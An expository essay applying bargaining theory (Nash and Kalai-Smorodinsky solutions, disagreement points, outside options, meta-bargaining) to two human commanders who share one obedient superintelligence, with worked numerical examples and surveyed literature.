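# Bargaining between rival commanders of one superintelligence: solutions, disagreement points and threats

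## What do rival commanders of one superintelligence bargain over?

Bargaining theory is the part of economics and game theory that studies parties who would all gain by cooperating but disagree about the terms. The usual example is a buyer and a seller who both want a sale, but at different prices. Theorists try to work out where the parties will settle, or where they should, and the answers depend heavily on what each party would get if the talks failed.

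Two commanders share a superintelligence but want different things from it. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at practically every task. A commander is a person or group whose orders the system obeys, alone or together with others (much of the literature says "principal"). The system, here called the servant, has no aims of its own. It is the only decisive force in the world, meaning that no combination of armies, governments or other AI systems could resist it or undo what it does.

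The case of two commanders sharing one superintelligence is a theoretical model. No existing AI system is perfectly obedient or irresistible, and it is an open question whether any single system could become so powerful. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper, considers the natural argument that the first power-seeking general AI would suppress all later ones if it gained power quickly compared with the lag before the second appeared, and finds it too vague as it stands. The model removes most of the usual sources of bargaining strength, such as an army or a rival offer, so that we can examine what strength remains.

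### Why rivals would share one system

*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) gives reasons why rivals might not build a separate AI system each. Torges worries that two systems, each faithful to its own developer, could still end up in a conflict that left both developers far worse off than a deal would have. He compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe but came close to it anyway. Torges thinks more intelligence would not remove the difficulty, because there is usually more than one reasonable way to divide the gains from a deal, and two independently developed systems may insist on different ones.

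Torges sees two options for developers. They can build separate systems whose bargaining behaviour is compatible, or they can build one system together, through anything from a joint engineering project to a full merger. A joint system has no second AI to bargain with. Such an agreement is also harder to back out of, and it ends the race between the projects. But a shared institution is costly to run, and Torges thinks this may lead developers to choose compatible systems instead. He knew of no real case in which organisations had merged, or built one system in place of several, to solve a coordination problem. CERN and the International Space Station are joint projects, but he says the partners came together mainly because the projects were too expensive to build alone.

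Shared command is therefore possible rather than likely. If it does come about, the developers must still agree on how the joint system will trade off their goals, and Torges accepts that a joint system makes it more important to find ways of accommodating their disagreements. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) lists the model spec (the document that sets out how a model should behave) of a jointly trained successor AI among the things AI agents might one day bargain over. Human developers could fight over such a document too.

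Torges has some hope that developers will find bargaining easier if they start early, because they do not yet know which terms would favour them. That advantage would presumably fade once the superintelligence was running and either commander could ask it what each arrangement would lead to.

### Utilities and the feasible set

The commanders bargain over what the superintelligence will do. Its possible actions differ in many ways, but bargaining theory reduces each outcome to two numbers, one for each commander.

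These numbers are utilities. A utility records how strongly someone prefers one prospect to another, and the standard way to measure it, which Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took over from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses lotteries. Assign 0 to commander B's worst outcome and 1 to its best. If B is indifferent between a certain quarter of all resources and a fair coin toss for everything or nothing, then a quarter has utility 0.5 for B. In general the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their chances:

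u[pX + (1 − p)Y] = p·u(X) + (1 − p)·u(Y)

The utility scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all of B's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the preferences they represent. So a utility of 0.7 for B and 0.5 for A does not mean that B is better off than A.

In the small example used throughout, the servant controls one unit of resources, of which A gets x and B gets 1 − x. A's utility is x, so A values every bit of resources equally. B's utility is √(1 − x), so B values the first bits most. A quarter of the resources gives B a utility of 0.5, as in the coin toss above, and half gives B about 0.71. If the servant does nothing, neither commander gets anything and both utilities are 0.

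The feasible set is the set of all utility pairs that the servant could bring about. In the example, it contains (0.5, 0.71), from an even split, (0, 0), from idleness, and wasteful outcomes such as (0.5, 0.3), in which the servant leaves some resources unused. The Pareto frontier is the outer edge of this set, where neither commander can gain unless the other loses. Here it is the curve on which B's utility equals √(1 − A's utility), and it includes the even split. Commanders who understand their situation have no good reason to settle for anything inside the curve, but they disagree about which point on it to choose.

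Theorists usually assume that the feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Lotteries guarantee this. Suppose the commanders face an indivisible choice between leaving a certain planet untouched, which A wants (utilities 1 for A and 0 for B), and settling it, which B wants (0 for A and 1 for B). Without lotteries, no feasible point lies between these two. If the servant draws lots and follows A's wish with probability p, the expected utilities are p for A and 1 − p for B, so varying p from 0 to 1 gives every point on the line between them. The same works for any two feasible outcomes. Nash needed convexity so that his solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two gains, would be unique.

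When resources are divisible, lotteries may add nothing. In the running example, a coin toss for everything gives (0.5, 0.5), while giving A three quarters for certain gives (0.75, 0.5), which is just as good for B and better for A. Where lotteries do help, a decisive servant has one advantage over human institutions, because the loser cannot physically prevent it from carrying out the result. The loser could still try to countermand the order, and whether that works depends on whose orders count.

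### Disagreement points and outside options

The command rule determines whose orders count. Under a joint rule, the servant carries out only the orders that both commanders give. Under a latest-word rule, it follows whichever commander spoke last. The choice affects which theory applies, because Nash's 1950 paper covers only situations in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. A joint rule meets that condition for orders given during the talks, but a latest-word rule does not, because either commander could use the servant against the other. The running example assumes a joint rule.

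The fallback is what happens if the commanders never agree. In the example, the servant stands idle forever. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities that the fallback gives them, here (0, 0). Nash assigns zero to the anticipation of no cooperation for both parties, which he can do because the utility scale is arbitrary. If the servant would instead give A a fifth of the resources and leave the rest unused, the disagreement point would be (0.2, 0), and A could reject any deal worth less than 0.2 to A.

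An outside option is something a commander can get by leaving the negotiation for good. The servant's charter might, for instance, contain a buy-out clause under which a commander who permanently resigns its command receives a fixed endowment. Since a commander gets this too without a deal, it is easy to confuse with a disagreement payoff. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, separates the two with the case of a quarrelling couple. Divorce is the outside option. Staying married and making life difficult for each other is what Muthoo calls the inside option, and this corresponds to the disagreement point. (Usage varies: DiGiovanni applies "outside options" to whatever the parties do after bargaining fails, including fighting.)

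Suppose both commanders value resources in direct proportion to their share and take turns making offers. Each refusal delays agreement by one round, and a share received a round later is worth only δ times as much, where δ is a little below 1 and the same for both. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys games of this kind. If neither commander has an outside option, the first proposer keeps a share p and offers the other 1 − p, which is just enough that the other gains nothing by refusing and proposing in the next round. So 1 − p = δp, which gives p = 1/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9 the shares are about 0.53 and 0.47, and both approach one half as δ approaches 1.

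Suppose one commander has an outside option, which it can take whenever it has just refused an offer. If the option is worth 0.3, the commander can threaten to leave, but staying is worth about 0.5, so the other commander can ignore the threat and the bargain does not change. If the option is worth 0.6, the commander would leave rather than accept half, so the other commander must offer 0.6 and has no reason to offer more.

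If the same 0.3 were the holder's disagreement payoff, and the other side's were 0, the Nash solution would give the holder 0.3 plus half of the remaining 0.7, or 0.65. The table compares the two readings of the 0.3 for very patient commanders.

| What the holder gets without a deal | Holder's share if this is an outside option | Holder's share if this is its disagreement payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
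| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Economists had often treated outside options as disagreement payoffs. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) called this naive. In its experiment, the prediction that an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would otherwise take it performed well against the conventional one.

The result depends on the assumption that a commander can leave only after refusing an offer. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that if a commander can instead leave right after the other side refuses its offer, the game has several equilibria, and in some of them the threat to walk away is credible. Adding parties also makes the outcome harder to predict, which is a good reason to begin with two commanders. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller facing two buyers, one who values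 the good at h and one who values it at a lower amount l. The outside option principle predicts a price of h/2 or l, whichever is higher, but they find that very patient parties could end up at any price from h/2 to h, possibly after costly delay. Even without outside options, when three bargainers take turns, any division can be supported as an equilibrium once δ is at least one half.

The right disagreement point depends on why the commanders would settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes two reasons: the parties prefer to agree sooner, and talks may break down. In both of its models, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as these pressures become small, provided the disagreement point fits the reason for settling. For the commanders, that point depends on what the superintelligence does while they argue if the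 pressure is delay, and on what it does after an event such as a commander's death has ended the talks for good if the pressure is the risk of breakdown.

The 1989 survey combines endless argument and breakdown in one formula. Set the utility of endless argument to 0 and let b be a commander's utility after a breakdown. If breakdowns occur at rate λ and the commander discounts the future at rate ρ, its disagreement utility is λb/(λ + ρ). With b = 0.4, this is 0.2 when λ equals ρ and 0.36 when λ is nine times ρ. Commanders who plan for centuries would presumably discount the future very little, so even a small risk of breakdown would make their disagreement utility depend mostly on what the superintelligence does after a breakdown.

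### Where the fallback comes from

In ordinary bargaining, the parties' circumstances determine what happens if they fail to agree. If a house sale falls through, the seller still has the house. If wage talks fail, the workers may strike, and the sizes of the union's strike fund and the firm's stock of finished goods affect which side the strike hurts more. States that cannot agree on a border may fight over it. In Esteban and Sákovics's theory of bargaining, the agreement depends on how such a direct conflict between the parties would turn out.

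When two commanders share one servant, their disagreement point depends on the servant's instructions rather than on outside circumstances, because only the servant can decide the conflict if they fall out. Even idleness is the result of an instruction. In the running example, somebody built the servant to do nothing without a joint order, which gives each commander a disagreement utility of 0. Another designer might have had it divide the resources equally or draw lots for command, and either choice would change what the commanders could hold out for.

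Whoever writes the fallback partly determines the agreement, so the commanders have much the same reason to fight over the fallback as over the agreement itself, and their talks about the fallback could fail too. Torges describes a similar regress among AI systems that try to settle on a common bargaining rule. Every candidate rule favours one of them, so they have to bargain over the rule as well. Before the servant exists, the regress can end, because rivals who cannot agree on a charter can still build two systems. Once the servant is running, they can't do that, and what each of them gets without a deal depends on what somebody wrote into the servant, or forgot to include, beforehand.

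## How do the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions divide what the servant can do?

Suppose for now that the servant stays idle if the commanders fail to agree, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). The commanders still have to choose a point on the Pareto frontier, where every point except the two ends is better than idleness for both. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for any given feasible set and disagreement point.

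Nash meant his rule as a prediction of what rational bargainers will agree on, while other theorists treat such rules as advice that an arbitrator could give (Kıbrıs 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). Either reading could apply to the commanders, who might haggle with each other or jointly order the servant to apply a rule. In both cases, theorists argue for a rule by its axioms, which are general properties that a good rule should have.

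### Nash's axioms and the product of gains

Nash assumed that the two bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's preferences. His solution rests on four axioms:

1. Pareto optimality: the bargainers do not settle on an outcome if another feasible outcome is better for both.
2. Symmetry: if the feasible set looks the same when the two bargainers swap places, they get equal utilities.
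3. Scale invariance: the outcome does not depend on the units in which we measure either bargainer's utility.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the bargainers would choose some outcome from a large set of options, and other options then disappear, they still choose it.

Nash treated scale invariance as part of what a utility is, and later writers list it separately. Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. It picks the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point:

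(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

In the running example, the product is x√(1 − x), where x is A's share of the resources. An even split gives 0.5 × 0.707 = 0.354. The product is largest at x = 2/3, where it is 0.667 × 0.577 = 0.385. Nash's solution therefore gives A two thirds of the resources.

The proof that these four general conditions lead to a product is short, and the example shows how it works. Scale invariance allows us to divide all of A's utilities by 0.667 and all of B's by 0.577. The Nash outcome is then (1, 1), and its product is 1.

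On these scales, no feasible outcome has utilities that add up to more than 2. If there were one, convexity would make the line segment between it and (1, 1) feasible, and points on that segment close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. That is impossible, because (1, 1) has the largest product. So the feasible set fits inside a symmetric set whose outer edge is the line where the two utilities add up to 2.

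If the servant could bring about everything in the bigger set, symmetry would give the commanders equal utilities and Pareto optimality would make those utilities as large as possible, so the solution would be (1, 1). This outcome remains when we remove those the servant cannot actually bring about, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is still the solution. Undoing the rescaling gives (0.667, 0.577).

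### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

The last step of the proof is the contested one. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity and kept the other three axioms. Monotonicity requires that if the set of options grows but the best that B could hope for stays the same, A does not end up worse off. The same holds with the roles reversed.

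The solution uses the ideal point, which combines the best utility that each commander could get if the other received only its disagreement utility. In the example, A could get 1 if B got nothing and B could get 1 if A got nothing, so the ideal point is (1, 1). No division of the resources reaches it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the point on the Pareto frontier where both commanders get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

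(u_A − d_A) / (ideal_A − d_A) = (u_B − d_B) / (ideal_B − d_B)

Here the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires x = √(1 − x), or x² + x − 1 = 0, so both utilities are 0.618. The rule goes back to Howard Raiffa in 1953, and the philosopher David Gauthier later used a closely related idea in his account of fair agreement.

Nash's proof starts from a set larger than the one the servant can achieve and removes options, while the proof for Kalai-Smorodinsky starts from a smaller set and adds them. Here the smaller set is the kite with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.618, 0.618) and (0, 1). The servant can bring about each corner, so by convexity it can bring about the whole kite. The kite is symmetric, so its solution is (0.618, 0.618). Adding the remaining options leaves the ideal point at (1, 1), so monotonicity implies that neither commander loses. Since (0.618, 0.618) lies on the Pareto frontier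 of the full set, neither can gain unless the other loses, so the solution doesn't change. When the ideal point is not (1, 1), we can first rescale the utilities so that it is.

### Why a flattening utility is a disadvantage

Nash's solution gives A twice as many resources as B, although they differ only in the shape of their utilities. From an even split, moving one hundredth of all resources from B to A raises A's utility by 2%. B loses 2% of its resources but only about 1% of its utility, because its utility is the square root of its resources, so the product of the two utilities grows. The product keeps growing until A has two thirds of the resources, where moving another hundredth would raise A's utility by 1.5% and lower B's by 1.5%.

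B's flattening utility also makes it risk-averse. B would accept a guaranteed quarter of the resources in place of a coin toss for all of them, while A would want half. In a negotiation that might fail, a risk-averse commander has more reason to accept a modest offer. Kıbrıs reports a general result from Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) that, under both solutions, a bargainer does better when its opponent is more risk-averse. If B's utility were linear like A's, both solutions would give each commander half the resources. With the square-root utility, B's share falls to 0.382 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 0.333 under Nash.

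B therefore has a reason to hide its risk aversion. Kıbrıs analyzes a game in which two bargainers declare their utilities and the Nash solution is applied to those declarations. If the commanders played this game, B would get half the resources instead of a third by claiming a linear utility. If A claimed a square-root utility while B claimed a linear one, A would get only a third. Claiming a linear utility is best for each commander whatever the other does, so they get equal shares.

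A superintelligence could probably work out B's true preferences. But under a joint rule it would investigate only if both commanders told it to, and B would refuse because it stands to lose a sixth of all resources if A learns the truth. The refusal might still give A a hint.

### When the servant discovers new options

So far, B should prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but new options can change this. Suppose the servant discovers a project that uses up all the resources, has utility 1.25 for A and is worth nothing to B. A's ideal utility rises from 1 to 1.25. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, A's utility must then be 1.25 times B's, so A gets 0.693 and B drops from 0.618 to 0.554. A receives a larger share of the resources even though the commanders do not carry out the project. Nash's solution stays at (0.667, 0.577), because the project is an irrelevant alternative.

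However, Nash's solution does not always protect B, because it includes the project once the project is worth more than 4/3 to A. If the project is worth 2 to A, both solutions are a coin toss between carrying it out and giving B everything, and B's expected utility is 0.5.

Suppose the servant instead discovers a more efficient way to serve A, which gives A a utility of 1 and still leaves B with 0.5. With lotteries, this raises what B could get at every level of A's utility above zero. The ideal point does not change. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, both commanders gain, and each gets 0.667. Under Nash, A gets 1 and B falls from 0.577 to 0.5.

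| What the servant discovers | Nash solution (A, B) | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.667, 0.577 | 0.618, 0.618 |
| A project worth 1.25 to A and 0 to B | 0.667, 0.577 | 0.693, 0.554 |
| A project worth 2 to A and 0 to B | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
| A method that gives A 1 and B 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.667, 0.667 |

A could argue that B's loss is fair because the 1.25 project means A now gives up more by compromising. Under Nash's solution, A gets only 53% of its ideal utility, while B gets 58%. B could answer that nobody is going to carry out the project, so it should not affect the bargain. Nash defended his axiom similarly, arguing that if two rational people would agree that a certain bargain is fair, they should also be willing to agree not to pursue bargains outside some smaller set that contains it.

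B's answer seems strong when one of the parties commands a superintelligence, since the servant could presumably find many extravagant projects that only A would love. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, A could gain by having it search for them. But Nash's solution is hard to defend to B in the case of the more efficient method, where B ends up worse off because the servant got better at serving both of them.

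Some papers weaken the independence axiom or do without it. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) applies the axiom only when a change in the options leaves each player's maximum utility the same. A project that raises A's maximum may then affect the outcome. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* derives Nash's solution without the axiom, using scale invariance and the Suppes-Sen principle of justice. This principle rejects an outcome if another feasible outcome would be better for both people, possibly after they swap places. Someone who dislikes the independence axiom may therefore still accept Nash's solution, but B still loses when the servant discovers the more efficient method.

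These losses matter more for commanders of a superintelligence than for most bargainers, because a large part of the servant's job is to discover new options. A commander who expects to lose from a discovery has a reason to veto the search for it. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, B would want to block research into projects that only A likes. Under Nash, B might even block research into methods that could benefit both.

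Kıbrıs describes a rule that avoids this problem. The egalitarian solution gives both bargainers the same gain in utility and makes that gain as large as possible. When the feasible set grows, neither bargainer loses. But equalising the gains requires comparing A's utility with B's.

### What it means not to compare utilities

Scale invariance rules out comparing one party's utility gain with the other's under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter a few small possessions. Under his solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the scales that Nash chose, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This does not mean that Bill got the better deal, because doubling all of Jack's utilities would raise Jack's gain to 10 without changing the recommended trade.

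An advantage of the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions is that a commander cannot get more by claiming to care more. In the running example, the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of utilities, gives A three quarters of the resources, but it gives everything to B if B persuades the servant to double all of B's utilities. Under the egalitarian rule, the same doubling hurts B. A's share rises from 0.618 to 0.828, because B then needs fewer resources to match A's gain. Under either rule, whoever sets the common scale can decide most of the bargain, so rival commanders would have strong reason to fight over it.

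Both solutions have the drawback that they ignore need. Suppose B wants resources to keep its people from starving, and A wants them for monuments. If their utilities have the same shapes as before, the division doesn't change. Kıbrıs mentions a related criticism by the economist John Roemer, that the theory treats two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same feasible utilities and disagreement point, however different they are in substance.

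The solutions can also favour a commander with extreme wants over a moderate one. Suppose B is instead a fanatic who gets utility 1 from controlling everything and 0 from anything less. A partial share is then worthless to B, so the Pareto frontier consists of lotteries between giving everything to A and giving everything to B. Both solutions recommend a fair coin toss. The fanatic gets half the resources on average, while the moderate B got a third under Nash and 38% under Kalai-Smorodinsky. B benefits from refusing to be satisfied with a part, and neither solution provides a way to tell whether B really has such preferences or deserves to benefit from them.

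### Unequal weights

The symmetry axiom is the easiest one to doubt in practice, since bargainers are often not equally strong. If we drop it and keep Nash's other axioms, we get the asymmetric Nash solutions, in which each gain has an exponent:

(u_A − d_A)^α × (u_B − d_B)^(1 − α)

The exponent α is A's weight, and 1 − α is B's. In the running example, A's share of the resources is 2α/(1 + α). Equal weights give A two thirds, as before, and a weight of 3/4 gives A 0.857. With a weight of 1/3, A gets half, so B needs twice A's weight to get an equal share, because B's utility flattens as its share grows.

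We can make any division of the resources the solution by choosing the right weights, so the weights explain a bargain only if we know where they come from. Gerchak (2015), in *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, notes that researchers introduced the weights to reflect differences in the players' power, but thinks that people do not understand their implications well. The more basic problem here is that neither commander has any force of its own, so it is unclear what a difference in power between them would consist of.

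The commanders could differ in bargaining skill. Nash justified symmetry by assuming equal skill, and a clever negotiator might well do better than a clumsy one. This difference should mostly disappear if both commanders can ask the same superintelligence for advice, but it could become very large if only one of them can.

Patience is a more durable source of bargaining weight. In the alternating-offer games that Binmore and colleagues studied, the more patient commander gets a larger weight. As the time between offers shrinks, A's weight approaches r_B/(r_A + r_B), where r_A and r_B are the commanders' discount rates. If A discounts its utility at 2% a year and B at 1%, A's weight is 1/3, and the commanders divide the resources equally. An elderly ruler might bargain badly against an institution that expects to last for centuries, even though the servant obeys them equally.

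The weights could also come from the number of people on each side. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, connects them to bargaining between several copies of each party. Suppose commander A is two people with identical utilities who get the same outcome, while B is one person. A's utility then appears twice in the product of the three gains, so A's weight is 2/3 and B's is 1/3, and A gets 0.8 of the resources. Weighting by numbers would give each commander a reason to recruit members before the bargaining starts, though it may sound democratic.

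Finally, somebody could write the weights into the servant's charter, perhaps in proportion to what each side paid for the project, but the commanders could then fight over the weights just as they could over the fallback.

### Disputes over the solution itself

Even if the commanders agree on the feasible set, the disagreement point and equal weights, A will want the Nash solution and B will want Kalai-Smorodinsky. After the discovery of the 1.25 project, their preferences would reverse. Can they bargain over which solution to use?

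Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, proposed a procedure for bargainers who propose different solutions. Each bargainer names a solution, which must be Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale-invariant, and give a bargainer at least as much when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. If the two solutions lead to different outcomes, the procedure removes every outcome that gives either bargainer more than its own solution would. The bargainers then apply their solutions to the remaining outcomes, and the process repeats.

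In the running example, A names Nash and asks for 0.667, while B names Kalai-Smorodinsky and asks for 0.618. The procedure removes every outcome that gives either commander more than it demanded. The Nash outcome (0.667, 0.577) is still available, so A's demand does not change. But B's best available utility falls from 1 to 0.618, while A's falls only to 0.667, so Kalai-Smorodinsky now gives B 0.597. B's demand falls to 0.587 in the next round and keeps approaching 0.577, the amount Nash's solution gives it, so B gains nothing by naming Kalai-Smorodinsky instead of Nash.

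Van Damme proved that Nash's solution is the only one that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem, so if both bargainers name it, neither can gain by naming something else. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, got the same result with a procedure that allows any solution and any number of players. Vartiainen (2007) reports that Border and Segal stated axioms for an arbitrator's preferences over solutions, and says that their analysis also supports Nash's.

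However, van Damme's procedure is expected to favour Nash because it works by removing options, and by the independence axiom Nash's solution does not change when unused options are removed. Kalai-Smorodinsky depends on the ideal point, which the procedure keeps lowering. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's procedure in 1988 so that Kalai-Smorodinsky wins, and *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* changes Chun's version so that the egalitarian solution wins.

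Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, found that van Damme's procedure can lead to an outcome that is not Pareto optimal, and repaired it without changing its conclusions. The repair does not settle the commanders' dispute, though. If A knows that van Damme's procedure leads to Nash and B knows that Chun's leads to Kalai-Smorodinsky, they will disagree about which procedure to use rather than which solution.

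A more modest approach is to build on what the two solutions have in common. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) describes a procedure that improves the disagreement point step by step until it reaches the Pareto frontier. In the running example, both proposals give A at least 0.618 and B at least 0.577. If the commanders take (0.618, 0.577) as their new disagreement point, little remains to bargain over, and both solutions now give A about 0.643 of the resources, roughly midway between their original proposals. Both commanders must still accept the procedure, but neither can predict that it will simply give the other side its way.

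### What happens if neither side gives way

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied bargainers who follow different ideas of fairness and have no procedure for resolving the difference. They call this normative disagreement. It causes problems when the situation is asymmetric and several rules look reasonable. In a symmetric case, such as the choice between leaving a planet untouched and settling it, any impartial rule leads to the same answer, a fair coin toss.

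In one of their games, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if their choices differ, both get nothing. Playing Bach and Stravinsky equally often, or tossing a coin between them, would give 3 and 1.5 on average. The utilitarian rule recommends Bach, the egalitarian rule recommends Stravinsky, and Nash's product is largest with the coin toss.

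The researchers trained AI agents separately to play games like this and then paired them up. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and another game with one obvious way to cooperate, agents typically cooperated with partners they had not trained with. In the asymmetric bargaining games, they did slightly worse with new partners who followed the same rule of fairness and much worse with partners who followed a different one. (The paper's overview of axioms says that under Kalai-Smorodinsky nobody loses when payoffs rise. The 1.25 project above is a counterexample.)

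These were small games with simple agents, and each player had its own AI system. Two commanders of one servant don't have to worry that their systems will clash. But under a joint rule, commanders who insist on different solutions never give a joint order, so both get nothing, as when one player chooses Bach and the other Stravinsky.

Stastny and colleagues also tried agents that accept several rules and switch when they notice their partner following another one. This helped a great deal, and cooperation broke down only when the two agents had no acceptable rule in common. But a stubborn partner can exploit a flexible agent, because an agent that accepts two rules will end up following whichever one its partner insists on.

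The commanders have the same problem, but in the running example each has much more to lose by insisting than to gain. If A insists on the Nash solution, it can get at most 0.667 instead of 0.618. If B never yields either, A gets 0. So if A can get 0.618 by giving way, it should insist only if it thinks the chance that B will never yield is less than about 7%. B's threshold is also about 7%. Sensible commanders would probably settle, but the one who seems more willing to leave the servant idle forever can expect to get its preferred solution.

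## What would the servant do if its commanders never agreed?

So far the servant has stayed idle whenever its commanders failed to agree. Whoever writes its instructions could instead have it keep following the last orders that both commanders gave, or restore the world to how it was before the servant existed. The servant could also pick one commander at random and obey only that one, or give each commander a fixed share of its capacity. It could even leave each commander with the worst outcome that commander might get.

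### Idleness, old orders and the old world

Idleness favours whichever commander is more content with a world in which the servant does nothing. It seems neutral in the running example because it gives both commanders 0, but that example assumes that both want the servant to do something. If A wants to leave a planet untouched and B wants to settle it, an idle servant gives A its favourite outcome without a deal, so A has no reason to concede anything. The disagreement point is then (1, 0), which is already on the Pareto frontier.

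Someone also has to define "idle." For a servant that already runs the power grid, it could mean switching the grid off, or keeping it running and starting nothing new. The second definition is close to another fallback, in which the servant continues to follow the last joint orders. Suppose those orders gave each commander 30% of the resources and kept the rest in reserve, and the commanders now disagree about the reserve. The disagreement point is (0.3, 0.548), and A ends up with about 51% of all resources under both solutions. A does worse than with an idle servant because 30% of the resources gives B more than half of its maximum utility but gives A only 30% of its own.

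Continuing the old orders favours whoever did well out of the last agreement. If that agreement used all the resources efficiently, any change would hurt one of the commanders, who can block it. Keeping the old orders in force is somebody's choice, even though their content is a historical fact. The rule also gives no fallback for the first negotiation, when there are no old orders. Orders meant to last a few years may suit one commander very badly after a century, so a commander who foresees a deadlock should be careful about agreeing to anything temporary.

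Restoring the old world seems to give a disagreement point based more on fact. Suppose that before the servant existed, A held the equivalent of 4% of the resources the servant now controls, and B held 1%. The disagreement point is then (0.04, 0.1), and A gets 0.64 of the resources under Nash's solution. This is slightly less than the 0.667 A gets with an idle servant, even though A used to be four times as rich as B. The first 1% of the resources is worth a lot to B, so getting it back improves B's fallback more than getting 4% back improves A's. If the servant had made the world a million times richer instead of twenty times, the old holdings would hardly matter to either commander, and the deal would be almost the same as with an idle servant.

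However, the instructions have to say which past to restore, and a commander who was ahead on a certain date will propose that date. The servant may also be unable to restore everything, since some people will have died in the meantime. If it imitates the old world instead, someone has to choose a method for predicting how that world would have continued, perhaps including who would have won a fight for control.

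### Moral theories that share one agent

Philosophers have faced the same problem in a setting with no earlier state to restore. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) consider a person who is unsure which of several moral theories is true, and they treat the theories as bargainers. The theories recommend different actions, but only the person can act, much as only the servant can act for the commanders. A theory's utility for an option is how good a choice the option is according to that theory, and the person's credences (degrees of belief) p₁ and p₂ are the exponents in an asymmetric Nash solution.

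The main rival approach multiplies each theory's values by the person's credence in it and adds up the results. This requires a common scale for the values of different theories, and many philosophers doubt that one exists. Bargaining theory requires a disagreement point instead of a common scale.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They therefore look for a disagreement point that makes the resulting advice sensible. They suggest the following candidates:

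- the lowest utilities: each theory gets the lowest utility that any option has according to it, counting either all the available options or only those on the Pareto frontier;
- random dictatorship: a lottery picks one theory, with chances equal to the credences, and the person does what that theory ranks highest;
- an exogenous point, meaning one that the theories' utilities do not determine, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best apart from morality.

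They prove that the first two are closely related. Suppose there are only two options and each theory prefers a different one. We can choose the scales so that the options have utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1), which makes the lowest utilities (0, 0). If these lowest utilities are the disagreement point and the person takes the first option with probability q, the Nash product is q^p₁ × (1 − q)^p₂. This is largest when q equals p₁, so Nash's solution is the same as random dictatorship. If two commanders with equal weights disagree about the planet, the solution is a fair coin toss.

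Rachmilevitch reports in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that on a triangle such as this one, every solution that is Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale-invariant gives everyone at least as much as a fair lottery would. The lottery here is already on the frontier, so all of these solutions, including Nash's, give the same payoffs as the lottery.

A good compromise changes the result. If the servant could settle part of the planet in a way that both commanders value at 0.7, Nash's solution would be to do so with certainty as long as A's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7.

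A different disagreement point can also change the result, even with only two options. Suppose that failing to agree about the planet is worth −1 to A and 0 to B. With equal weights, Nash's solution is now to settle the planet for certain, as B wants. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a general condition for such cases. Under it, even if A's weight is 99% and B's is 1%, B gets its way for certain when failing to agree is worth less than −99 to A. They discuss this as a possible form of fanaticism, in which a person acts on a theory they are almost certain is false.

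A disagreement point set at the lowest utilities over all options is especially vulnerable to this. In another of their examples, a philanthropist splits his credence equally between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He receives applications for cash transfers (worth 10 on the first theory and 10 on the second), vegan leaflets (20 and 0), and the eradication of a disease (15 and 9). The lowest utilities among these three give a disagreement point of (10, 0), and he should fund the eradication. If someone also applies to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals (−50 and 0), the disagreement point drops to (−50, 0), and the cash transfers win with a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for the eradication. An application he should obviously reject has changed which of the others he funds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat such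 shifts as a reason to count only the options on the frontier.

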